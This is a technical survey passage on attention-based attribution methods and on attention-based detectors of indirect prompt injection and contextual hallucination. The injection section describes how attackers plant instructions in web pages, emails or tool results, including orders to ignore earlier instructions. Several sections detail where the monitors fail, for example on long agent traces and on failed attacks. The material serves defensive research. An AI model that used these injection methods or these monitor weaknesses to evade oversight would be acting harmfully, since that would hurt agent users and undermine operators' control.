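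The top-k drop covers only the highest scores. It is the loss in log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources disappear together:

top-k drop = log p(Y | full prompt) − log p(Y | prompt without the top k sources)

A drop of 1.0 means the response is 37% as probable as before. The LDS also depends on the order of the weaker sources, so it suits an operator who wants a full ranking, while the top-k drop suits one who wants a shortlist.

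Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both measures, with k = 5, on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini for summaries and question answering. They also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, scoring how much its final response depended on each part of its intermediate thoughts. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention, which had been accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. AT2 did well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. It also beat gradients and performed about as well as fitting a separate regression for each output using a substantial number of ablations.

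The coefficients with the largest magnitudes were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of the other two models. The coefficients show which heads' attention predicts ablation effects, but finding the heads a model depends on requires ablating the heads themselves, as *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does before fitting a linear regression to the results.

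### Streaming attributions while a model reasons about an image

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to models that write out long reasoning about an image before they answer. Its method, VSTREAM, scores the parts of the image after every reasoning step, while the model is writing the next one.

A separate vision model first divides the image into regions, typically 16 to 128, that follow objects, blocks of text or parts of a diagram. VSTREAM then averages each head's attention from a reasoning step to each region and applies one coefficient per head. Kang and colleagues trained the coefficients on 2,000 examples with 32 random ablations each, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

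The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. AttnLRP passes the output's score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Token activation maps are a version of norm-weighted attention.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
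| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

VSTREAM is at most marginally better than AttnLRP on the LDS. On the other three models it scored 0.70 each time, against 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71 for AttnLRP. Its main advantage is speed, as it takes less than a hundredth of the time.

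Random scores probably reach an LDS of 0.31, rather than about zero, because ablations that keep more regions have a larger sum of positive scores and usually a more probable response. The sum of scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a correlation of about 0.87 with the number of regions kept. Predicting from that number alone would therefore give an LDS of roughly 0.31 / 0.87, or 0.36, which is barely below the 0.40 for average attention.

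The token activation maps deserve more discussion than Kang and colleagues give them. Without any fitted coefficients, they close most of the gap on the LDS between average attention and VSTREAM. Much of that gap may therefore arise because averaging ignores the length of the value vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues had already found to matter in BERT. The method was slow in this comparison, but its formula doesn't need a backward pass.

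VSTREAM's predictions for individual regions had an R² of 0.65 with the measured effects, so the typical error was 59% as large as the variation between regions. Replacing the linear sum with a small neural network that had 256 times as many parameters raised R² only to 0.67. Any information the predictions lack is probably absent from the attention weights, so a more flexible formula would not supply it.

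### A consistency score without any fitting

Fitting requires ablations and access to the model's internals. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, proposed a fixed formula that needs only the attention weights. Their multi-layer attention consistency score (MACS) takes the largest weight that any head in a layer gives to input token i, and multiplies these maxima across the layers:

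Cᵢ = Πₗ [α maxₕ aᵢ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ + (1 − α)]

They set α to 0.8, so a layer that gives a token no attention multiplies that token's score by 0.2 instead of zero. Before taking the maximum, they spread any attention to earlier output evenly over the input tokens, though leaving this step out hardly changed the results.

The product is much higher for tokens that receive some attention in every layer. In a 32-layer model, a token with a maximum weight of 0.1 in every layer scores about 100 times higher than one with a weight of 0.9 in four layers and none in the others. MACS may therefore give a low rank to a fact that the model attends to in just a few layers, while an attention sink can get a very high score. Lan and colleagues' test avoided the most obvious sinks because it scored only the tokens of the supplied passage and excluded special tokens.

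The evaluation used 350 questions about short passages, with Llama 3.1-8B. One measure was the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the words of the correct answer in the passage. The faithfulness test blocked attention to up to 20% of the tokens, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring ones, and compared how much the model's response changed. AtMan is a perturbation method that changes attention scores one token at a time.

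| Method | Finding the answer | Faithfulness (text overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout and MACS use the same attention weights, so the whole difference between their results comes from the formula. Taking the mean over heads instead of the maximum lowered the first measure to 0.570, still far above rollout's score.

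The figures for finding the answer overstate the performance of every method that produces a new map for each token, because Lan and colleagues counted only the generation step at which the map best matched the correct answer for each question. An operator who doesn't know the answer can't choose that step. The measure also tests whether a score points to the correct answer rather than to whatever influenced the response. The faithfulness column tests influence, and MACS does about as well as AttnLRP on it. MACS slowed generation by 23% and AttnLRP slowed it by 53%.

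Lan and colleagues did not report MACS's LDS or compare MACS with AT2, so it is unclear how much accuracy an operator loses by skipping the fit. MACS makes sense as a first attempt on a new model and as a baseline that any fitted method should beat.

### The recipe depends on the architecture

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, ran AT2 on newer models and found that the method as published could fail badly. They used language models as classifiers, which return a probability for each answer option without writing any text. They measured how often the top-ranked passage was one that human annotators had marked as evidence.

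On four models based on Gemma 4, AT2 with all heads reached only 28% to 43%. Many layers in these models let a token attend to at most the preceding 1,024 tokens. When Cheng and colleagues used only the layers that can attend to the whole prompt, AT2 reached 42% to 64%. In some Qwen models, most layers use linear attention, which has no softmax weights to block. A "removed" token would still influence the output through those layers and make AT2's training data wrong, so Cheng and colleagues deleted the tokens from the text instead.

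Their own method, also called Jevidence, differs from AT2 in two main ways. It learns from leave-one-out effects instead of random ablations, and for each head it uses the attention from several positions at the end of the prompt, not just the last one. The extra positions brought the largest gain over AT2, which fits Kadir and Sonntag's finding that the choice of reading position can decide whether a set of heads looks important.

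In 20 of 24 models, Jevidence ranked marked evidence first more often than leave-one-out did, even though its training data came from leave-one-out. The two methods performed about equally well when removing one passage could change the answer. Jevidence did better when it could not, such as when the document contained the same evidence twice. Leave-one-out misses repeated text because removing one copy leaves the other in place, but Jevidence still counts the attention to each copy. This could help a monitor when an attacker repeats an instruction.

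### Scores for outputs that are wrong

Kang and colleagues trained VSTREAM only on examples the model had answered correctly, so that the coefficients would reflect successful reasoning. They acknowledge that the scores may be less well calibrated when the reasoning is wrong, which is when a safety monitor matters most. Their protocol lists the filter for correct answers before the train-test split, which suggests that the LDS of 0.72 also describes mostly correct cases.

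Kang and colleagues measured how well VSTREAM predicts ablation effects in failed reasoning. R² stayed stable from the first step to the last for correct answers, whereas it fell after about 20% of the reasoning for incorrect ones. They treat this fall as an early warning, but computing R² requires measured ablation effects, so an operator would have to run the ablations that VSTREAM was meant to replace. Without them, the operator could not tell from the map that it had become less accurate.

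The way the scores move during reasoning can help predict failure without any ablations. Kang and colleagues traced how the scores shifted from one reasoning step to the next, then divided the total distance they moved by the distance between their start and end points. On Qwen3-VL, this ratio averaged 13.7 for correct answers and 25.4 for incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 12.0 and 26.1. After 30% of the reasoning, the ratio predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69. This is better than chance, but too weak to be the only reason for stopping a model, and a low ratio would not justify clearing an answer.

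The evidence on invented objects is less consistent. In questions about whether an object is present in an image, scores were slightly more concentrated on a few regions when the model named something that wasn't there (0.228, against 0.209 for correct answers). In 2,000 image captions, those with higher concentration also tended to contain more invented objects (rank correlation 0.46). But when Kang and colleagues discuss individual failures, they describe the maps for ungrounded text as often diffuse. An operator therefore would not know whether to set the alarm for unusually high or unusually low concentration.

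Jevidence has a different problem with wrong answers, which is that it was better than leave-one-out at finding the marked evidence even when the model had answered incorrectly. Cheng and colleagues also used 550 questions about financial reports to ask the model whether a proposed figure was correct. Replacing the correct figure with a wrong one, or with the letter x, hardly affected how often Jevidence found the evidence, but in some cases reduced leave-one-out's success by 60% or more.

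Cheng and colleagues count this as robustness, since they aim to find the text that answers the question, whatever the model does with it. The same stability can mislead someone investigating a failure. Suppose a model approves a payment because of an injected note, but the scores point to the genuine invoice. The reviewer sees the invoice cited for the decision and has no reason to look for the note. The scores may still be accurate in one sense, because a model can attend to the right passage and misread it. To tell the two cases apart, the reviewer has to delete the invoice and the note separately and check which deletion changes the decision.

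Training on failures might reduce the problem. An operator could include wrong answers, successful injections and refused injections in the ablation data, then report the LDS separately for each group. A single average would mostly reflect ordinary correct answers, because they are the most common.

### New tasks and new models

AT2's coefficients transferred well between ordinary text tasks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version on examples from each task and another on general instructions with supporting text, and the two performed similarly. The coefficients also worked when the sources were whole sentences, although they had been trained on single-token sources.

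Kang and colleagues found larger losses with images. The table gives the LDS and top-5 drop on Qwen3-VL for coefficients trained on one type of task and tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | LDS | Top-5 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | Science | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Documents | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Documents | Documents | 0.70 | 0.78 |
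| All five types | Documents | 0.74 | 1.09 |

When coefficients trained on mathematics are applied to documents, the LDS falls by less than a quarter but the top-5 drop score falls by almost 40%, so identification of the most important regions declines more than the overall ranking. The transferred coefficients still beat average attention, which scored 0.42 and 0.33 on these two document metrics. On medical scans, coefficients trained only on natural images reached an LDS of 0.67, about the same as AttnLRP's 0.66.

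None of these tests included an attacker. The closest evidence is discouraging, though it comes from classifiers that learn head weights from attack labels instead of ablations. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), the weights learned on one set of agent tasks were almost unrelated to those learned on any other dataset. Ablation effects may be a more stable target than attack labels, but testing this would require measuring the LDS on prompts with injected instructions.

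Coefficients trained for one model do not carry over to another. Head 4 in layer 19 has no counterpart in a model with a different number of layers, and Kang and colleagues trained a new set of coefficients for each of their four models. Retraining the same architecture may also require new coefficients. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared models trained from different random starting points and found that heads in the middle layers varied the most, while the residual stream was much more stable. Variation in the middle layers would be a particular problem for a model like Phi-3.5-mini, whose largest coefficients are there.

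### After fine-tuning

A more common change is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. The number of heads stays the same, so the old coefficients still produce scores, and the software would give no warning if they no longer fit. There appear to be no published tests of fitted coefficients before and after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues studied four fine-tuned models and their originals, but trained separate coefficients for each model. For the largest Gemma model, the best number of extra reading positions was 3 for the original and 11 for the fine-tuned version, which is weak evidence that the original settings would not have been ideal after fine-tuning.

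Other studies measured how much the attention itself changes. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all the parameters of four small models for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared each head's attention before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical weights:

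KL = Σⱼ aⱼ(before) × ln[aⱼ(before) / aⱼ(after)]

The layer averages were between about 0 and 1 for Llama-2-7B, but between about 7 and 10 for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. A value of 7 means that a head's attention to the tokens it used to attend to has typically fallen by a factor of about 1,100. Coefficients fitted to the old attention patterns are very unlikely to remain valid after a change that large.

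Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters also changes what heads attend to. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned this way to judge whether documents match a query. Attention to matching words generally decreased from layer 11 onwards, while attention between the document and the query increased in layers 8 to 22.

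Changes in attention alone do not show whether the coefficients need refitting. Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention changed most were generally not the ones that contributed most to the task. A small shift in an important layer could therefore matter a lot, even when a larger shift elsewhere is harmless.

Measuring the LDS again on the fine-tuned model would be a direct check. With 32 ablations for each of 200 prompts, this takes 6,400 forward passes, a tenth of the computation needed to train AT2. The sample should include failures and injected instructions, since the LDS could stay high on ordinary prompts but fall on the cases the monitor is meant to catch.

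## Detecting injected instructions from attention

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call. As *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes, an application usually retrieves data to carry out a user's instruction and puts both into a single prompt, so an attacker who controls the data can add their own task. Some attackers simply append the task. Others precede it with line breaks that suggest a fresh start, an order to ignore earlier instructions, or a fake answer to the user's task, meant to make the model move on to the attacker's.

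Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so a model can't follow planted text without drawing on it through its attention heads. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested this causally by giving every head a learned gate for untrusted text. The gate adds log σ(g) to a token's score before the softmax, where σ(g) lies between 0 and 1, so a σ(g) of 0.1 cuts the token's weight to a tenth before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The rest of the model is unchanged. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in up to 99% of cases against the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, but in at most 1% against the gated version. On most agent benchmarks, the gates reduced the model's usefulness little or not at all.

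A model that summarises a web page has to attend to the page whether or not it contains an attack, so high total attention to untrusted text isn't evidence of an attack. But if gates can stop a model from following instructions in a text while it still reads the text, as in the last result, some heads probably matter more for following instructions than for reading. A detector needs to find heads whose attention differs between the two.

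### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared the last prompt token's attention on normal and attacked prompts. In certain attention heads, this token attends mostly to the user's instruction, but when the data contain an injection, much of that attention moves to the injected text. Hung and colleagues call this shift the distraction effect and built a detector based on it.

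The detector first computes a focus score for each head. If A(I) is the head's total attention from the last prompt token to the instruction, and A(D) its total attention to the data, then

f = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

The paper defines the score as A(I) alone, but the public code uses this ratio. The ratio has the advantage of leaving out the attention sink. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the first token, 30% to the instruction and 10% to the data has a focus score of 0.75. If an injection swaps the last two figures, the score falls to 0.25.

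The next step selects the heads. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences to serve as harmless data, with an instruction to say a particular word. They made 30 attacks by adding an order to ignore this instruction and say something else. A head qualifies if its scores on the two sets are far apart compared with their spread:

μ(normal) − kσ(normal) > μ(attack) + kσ(attack)

Here μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and k is 4. Suppose a head's mean falls from 0.80 to 0.30 under attack. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the head qualifies because the normal mean minus four standard deviations (0.60) is greater than the attack mean plus four standard deviations (0.50). If both are 0.08, these values become 0.48 and 0.62, so the head does not qualify.

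For a new prompt, the detector averages the selected heads' focus scores and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The method needs no real attacks. Hung and colleagues call it training-free, although the 60 synthetic prompts are in effect a small training set.

They tested it on two collections of short prompts, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC, as a range where it varies by model.

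| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt-Guard, a trained text classifier | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI, a trained text classifier | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Asking the model whether the data are safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Checking whether the model still repeats a secret key | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

Very few heads produced these results. In Llama 3, k = 4 selects about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%) and gives an AUROC of 0.986 on the deepset prompts. The AUROC falls to 0.821 with all the heads, and to 0.869 when the rule is tightened until about one head remains.

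Hung and colleagues also made two claims that later studies tested. They reported that the heads with the largest shifts were the same across datasets, so heads selected once on synthetic prompts should work on any dataset. They also considered the drop in the score on longer data negligible.

A detector with more training can get more information from the same attention weights. Zhong and colleagues trained a small network on the attention that every head gives to each input token from up to 32 response tokens. The network labels each input token and flags the prompt if it finds more than five suspicious tokens in a row. On 10,000 short test prompts for Llama 3, half of which contained attacks, it classified 99.4% correctly, compared with 83.2% for Attention Tracker. It can also delete the suspicious tokens, which lowered the attack success rate from 60.8% to 0.2%. The comparison with Attention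 Tracker favours Zhong's network, which was trained on 95,000 injected examples from the same dataset. Because the network uses attention from the response, it also can't flag an attack before the model starts generating.

### Present or successful

All these figures count a prompt as a bad case if it contains an injection, even if the model ignores it. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B while it classified the sentiment of short texts. With the plainest instructions, 322 of the attacks failed. When the prompt repeated the task after the data, all 500 failed. A detector that blocks every injection would have stopped tasks that the model was going to complete correctly.

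BASIS therefore trains two probes on the focus scores of all the heads. The existence probe learns to separate clean prompts from attacked ones. The breach probe is trained only on attacked prompts and learns to predict which injected instructions the model followed. Each probe is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The system rejects a prompt only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds.

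The existence probe and Attention Tracker both detected whether an injection was present with an average AUROC of 1.000 across six models and four tasks. These scores reflect how easy the attacks were to detect as much as how good the detectors are. Nearly all the attacks were blunt commands, such as an order to reply with exactly one given phrase, and every standard attack ended with the same sentence forbidding any other output.

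Predicting whether an attack would succeed was harder. Among attacked prompts, the existence probe's score separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of only 0.707, while the breach probe reached 0.953. In the sentiment test with the plainest instructions, the two probes together rejected about 40 of the 322 failed attacks and let through eight of the 178 successful ones.

Most of this improvement comes from the labels. Qin and colleagues also trained a single probe on all prompts, labelling successful attacks as bad and everything else as good, and it reached an AUROC of 0.949. The formula for the score hardly mattered. Attention to the instruction, attention to the data, their difference and their ratio all gave an AUROC of about 0.95 for successful attacks. An operator who wants to detect successful attacks should therefore put effort into finding out which attacks succeeded.

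The two probes rely on different heads. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about 10 heads per task, nearly all of which attended less to the instruction when an injection was present. The breach probe used 100 to 300, with similar numbers of positive and negative coefficients. Part of this difference comes from the settings, because Qin and colleagues chose a penalty 60 times stronger for the existence probe. But the existence probe kept its perfect AUROC as the penalty removed most of its heads, while the breach probe gradually lost accuracy. Information about whether a model obeys an injection seems to be spread across more heads than information about whether an injection is present.

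Qin and colleagues also propose using the breach probe to compare wordings of the instruction before deployment. They define a wording's robustness score as 1 minus the probe's average prediction over many attacks. Across 144 combinations of model, task and wording, this score had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the attacks' actual success rate. Part of that correlation comes from the method itself, because a logistic regression's average prediction tends to match the success rate in its training data. Training the probe also requires running the attacks and recording which ones work, so a developer could count the successes instead.

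### The same detectors on successful and failed attacks

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared Attention Tracker with four detectors that read hidden states, using larger models and less obvious attacks. They ran 2,000 attacks on Qwen3.6-35B and 2,000 on Gemma-4-26B, with the injections placed inside plausible material such as support tickets, login records and build scripts. Another 1,000 harmless prompts served as controls for both models. All the prompts had separate fields for the user's task and the external content.

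Gupta and Tembey had another language model judge twice, with different instructions, whether each attack had succeeded. They sent disagreements and uncertain cases to a further review. An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly did what the attacker had asked. Quoting, translating or refusing the injection did not count. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. No detector had access to these labels. Attention Tracker used 60 synthetic prompts to choose its heads, as before, and selected 19 on Qwen and 12 on Gemma.

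Another detector, PIShield (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a linear classifier trained to separate clean from injected text using the hidden state of the last prompt token. The concept probe translates hidden states into words and checks for words such as "injection" and "fraud". The role probe measures how closely the model's representation of the external content resembles that of a system message. The exposure probe, trained on agent tasks, predicts whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The table gives each detector's AUROC against the same harmless prompts.

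| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concept probe | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at finding successful attacks on both models, but much worse at finding failed ones. PIShield was better at finding failed attacks than successful ones. On Qwen, it ranked a failed attack above a harmless prompt 90% of the time, but a successful attack only 64% of the time.

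Gupta and Tembey explain this as the difference between recognising an injection and being influenced by it. A model can easily represent a crude injection as suspicious, which raises the score of a probe trained to recognise injected text, and the model may then refuse the injection. A subtler injection is harder to recognise and more likely to work. Attention Tracker measures how the last token divides its attention between the instruction and the data just before the model answers, without checking whether the data looks like an injection. On Qwen, the data received on average 81% of this attention in successful attacks and 48% in failed ones.

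The explanation fits Hung and colleagues' finding that kinds of attack with higher success rates drew more attention away from the instruction. It doesn't fit every row of the table, because the exposure probe also learned to detect the presence of injections yet did better on successful attacks. The training target alone therefore does not determine the pattern. Recognizing an injection also does not reliably protect a model. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which the exposure probe flagged 634 steps with an injection. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly noted the risk but took no defensive action.

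The attention score might instead reflect differences in wording, length or source between successful and failed attacks. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that told the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request, and kept the versions that then worked. On Gemma these made up 234 of the 569 successes, or 41%. If the added sentence attracts attention whether or not the model obeys it, the Gemma result is inflated. But on Qwen only 53 of the 800 successes were produced this way and the gap was just as large, so the added sentence can't be the main cause of the gap.

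A single AUROC for injection detection depends on the mix of successful and failed attacks. Attention Tracker's overall AUROC on Qwen was 0.794, the weighted average of 0.949 on the 40% of attacks that succeeded and 0.691 on the 60% that failed. The same detector would have scored about 0.72 if 10% of attacks had succeeded, and about 0.92 if 90% had.

Low scores also call for caution. If the model ignores an injection, Attention Tracker may give the prompt a score close to that of a harmless one. This is fine if the operator only cares about the current answer, but an agent usually keeps earlier tool results in its context, so an injection that fails at one step might still succeed later.

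### Agent traces

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, by Amelia Kawasaki and Stefan Lee, is the study mentioned earlier that found head weights learned on agent tasks hardly resembled those learned on other data. Kawasaki and Lee corrected an error in the public code that misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data, then tested Attention Tracker on the five models that Hung and colleagues had used. They confirmed the original result on the short deepset prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97.

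Kawasaki and Lee then used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with tools while attackers plant instructions in the tool results. They scored each prompt at the step where the agent reads the tool result, treating the user's task as the instruction and the tool result as the data. The average AUROC fell to 0.57, with a range from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2. The average was 0.72 on a collection of simulated tool results and 0.89 on a collection of attack emails.

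Choosing the heads again with AgentDojo examples barely helped, raising the average to 0.62. So Kawasaki and Lee replaced the selection rule with a classifier that uses all the heads. It adds up their focus scores with a weight for each head of approximately

w = (μ(attack) − μ(clean)) / (σ²(attack) + σ²(clean))

A head whose mean attention to the instruction falls from 0.80 to 0.60 under attack, with variances of 0.01, gets a weight of −10. A head whose mean rises from 0.30 to 0.40, with the same variances, gets +5. Attention Tracker would discard the second head, however consistent its shift, because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls under attack.

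The table gives the average AUROC on AgentDojo after training on different data. The hidden-state classifier is a logistic regression on the last layer's activations.

| Training data | Attention Tracker | All heads | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 | – |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Simulated tool results | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Attack emails | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
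| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

With training data from AgentDojo itself, attention over all heads separates attacked from clean tool results well, but without such data it does little better than chance. The attention weights therefore contain the information, but in different heads or in a different direction than a developer would expect from other datasets.

In Qwen2-1.5B, the model that Kawasaki and Lee examined most closely, the direction of the attention shifts differed sharply between AgentDojo and the other datasets. On AgentDojo, 42% of the model's heads attended more to the instruction during an attack, and these heads held 27% of the total squared weight. On every other dataset, such heads held less than 4%. This would also explain how the model's AUROC could fall below 0.5. If the shifts in the selected heads are absent or reversed, an attack can look more focused on the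 user's task than a clean prompt does.

The breach probe in BASIS also had many positive coefficients, but the two findings may not be related. In Kawasaki and Lee's formula, each weight depends on one head alone, so its sign shows the direction of the shift. The breach probe is a regression on many correlated heads, so a positive coefficient may only be correcting for other heads and need not mean that the head's score rises in successful attacks. If the findings are related, perhaps some heads attend back to the user's task when the data contradict it.

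The AgentDojo results come from 51 samples, split between training and testing. Even if all 51 had been used for testing and half had been attacks, the standard error of one model's AUROC near 0.57 would be about 0.08. Kawasaki and Lee give a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for the in-domain figure of 0.94, which accounts for the small test set but not the small training set. When Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data, a quarter of the heads in Qwen2 did not reliably keep the same sign. The fall from 0.97 is far too large to be due to chance, but the share of reversed heads is a rough estimate.

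A more flexible classifier transferred worse. When Kawasaki and Lee modelled the correlations between heads in the same layer, Qwen2's in-domain AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.98, but its AUROC on the other three datasets fell from 0.81–0.86 to 0.26–0.57.

Across all 12 pairings of different training and test data, the all-heads classifier averaged 0.79, Attention Tracker 0.75 and the hidden-state classifier 0.58. This is limited evidence in favour of attention, because the hidden-state classifier had thousands of features to fit, sometimes from a few dozen examples, and used the last layer, which Zou and colleagues found was not the best one for this purpose. They trained PIShield on 20,000 examples of up to 10,000 words, and it transferred well to several benchmarks. The contrast suggests that attention has an advantage when training data are scarce, because a few hundred focus scores are harder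 to overfit and carry less information about the wording of particular examples.

### Why the two studies disagree

Gupta and Tembey's study alone would lead an operator to expect Attention Tracker to catch most successful injections, while Kawasaki and Lee's alone would lead them not to install it in an agent. The studies' main figures, 0.949 and 0.887 in one and 0.57 in the other, measure different things.

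Kawasaki and Lee counted every prompt with an injection as an attack, whether or not the model obeyed, so their result is comparable to Gupta and Tembey's overall AUROCs of 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma. Those average 0.75, which is 0.18 above Kawasaki and Lee's result. Gupta and Tembey's average for successful attacks alone is 0.92, which is 0.35 above it. The difference in labels therefore accounts for about half of the apparent disagreement. It would account for more if most of the AgentDojo attacks failed on these models, since failed attacks on Gemma had an AUROC of only 0.636.

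Input length probably explains part of the rest. AgentDojo prompts are much longer than the deepset ones, and Kawasaki and Lee found that the focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. For example, suppose the instruction has 20 tokens, and each attracts ten times as much attention as an ordinary data token. With 50 data tokens, the focus score is 200 / (200 + 50) = 0.80. A 20-token injection that attracts as much attention as the instruction lowers it to 200 / 450 = 0.44. With 2,000 data tokens, the clean score is 200 / 2,200 = 0.09 and the attacked score is 200 / 2,400 = 0.08. The clean score is far below any threshold set on short prompts, and the injection hardly changes it.

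Attention in real heads is diluted less than the calculation assumes. *LongGuard* (2026) measured how much attention guardrail models, which judge whether a text is unsafe, gave to an unsafe passage surrounded by harmless filler. When the prompt grew 128-fold, from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five. This decline is much smaller than the growth in length, as Hung and colleagues had said, but it is not negligible. Zou and colleagues found that Attention Tracker flagged at least 98% of clean long documents.

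The length of a text may affect detection less than its content does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) concludes that, when models retrieve facts from long texts, competing statements cause most of the accuracy loss that appears to come from length. A bank statement or a chat log is full of names, dates and amounts that bear on the user's request, and these may draw attention away from the original instruction as an injection would. Irrelevant filler of the same length would be an easier test for a detector.

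The prompts also differed in how clearly they marked the boundary between instruction and data. Gupta and Tembey put the two in labelled fields, and acknowledge that this makes the boundary more explicit than it may be in a real agent's context. AgentDojo's tool results have their own structure, and a planted instruction can look like another record. Neither study varied the format, so the size of its effect is unknown.

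Finally, the models differed in age and size. Kawasaki and Lee used models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters, while Gupta and Tembey used two from 2026 with around 30 billion. Attention Tracker worked well even on the newer Qwen, where only every fourth layer has ordinary attention weights.

A researcher could test these explanations by repeating Gupta and Tembey's experiment with the same models, attacks and labels but different external content. One version would lengthen the content with realistic records, and another would remove the field names. If the AUROC for successful attacks stayed near 0.9 in both versions, the labels and the older models would be the likely reasons for the poor result on AgentDojo.

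An agent's operator doesn't have to wait for that experiment. The most promising design combines the two lines of work by training a classifier over all heads on the agent's own traces, with labels for whether each attack succeeded. Qin and colleagues needed only about 100 labelled attacks to reach a breach AUROC above 0.95, but they used short prompts with a single task. Long traces with many kinds of tool result would probably need more. The test set should also include clean tool results as long as the attacked ones, because an injection adds text, and a classifier trained on a few dozen traces could learn to detect the extra length instead.

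## Detecting unsupported answers and jailbreaks from attention

Besides obeying injected instructions that it should ignore, a model can give an answer that does not match the correct facts in its prompt. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) call this a contextual hallucination in *Lookback Lens*. They used GPT-4o to check the output of Llama-2-7B and found contextual hallucinations in about half of its 1,000 news summaries and a third of its 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents. If a model attends less to the document while it hallucinates, a monitor might detect the hallucination before the answer is finished.

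### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues compare a head's attention to the prompt with its attention to what the model has already written. For a prompt of N tokens and an output of t − 1 tokens so far, they take the average weight per token in each part:

C = (1 / N) Σ aᵢ over the prompt tokens

G = (1 / (t − 1)) Σ aⱼ over the generated tokens

lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

Suppose the prompt has 500 tokens, the model has written 100, and a head gives 80% of its attention to the prompt and the rest to the written tokens. The average attention per token is 0.0016 for the prompt and 0.0020 for the written tokens, so the ratio is 0.44. If the head gave the prompt 40%, the ratio would be 0.12. Because the formula uses averages, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5, however long the prompt and the written text are. The focus score in Attention Tracker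 uses totals instead, so it depends on length.

A logistic regression takes each head's ratio, averaged over a stretch of output, and predicts whether the source supports that stretch. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2-7B. The value before the slash is for the detector trained on question answering, and the value after it is for the detector trained on summaries.

| Text the detector scores | Same task | Other task |
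|---|---|---|
| Spans marked in advance | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Windows of eight tokens | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.66 |

Each of the marked spans is either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, and a monitor would not have their boundaries. The second row is therefore closer to real use, and in that row the detector loses much of its accuracy on a new task.

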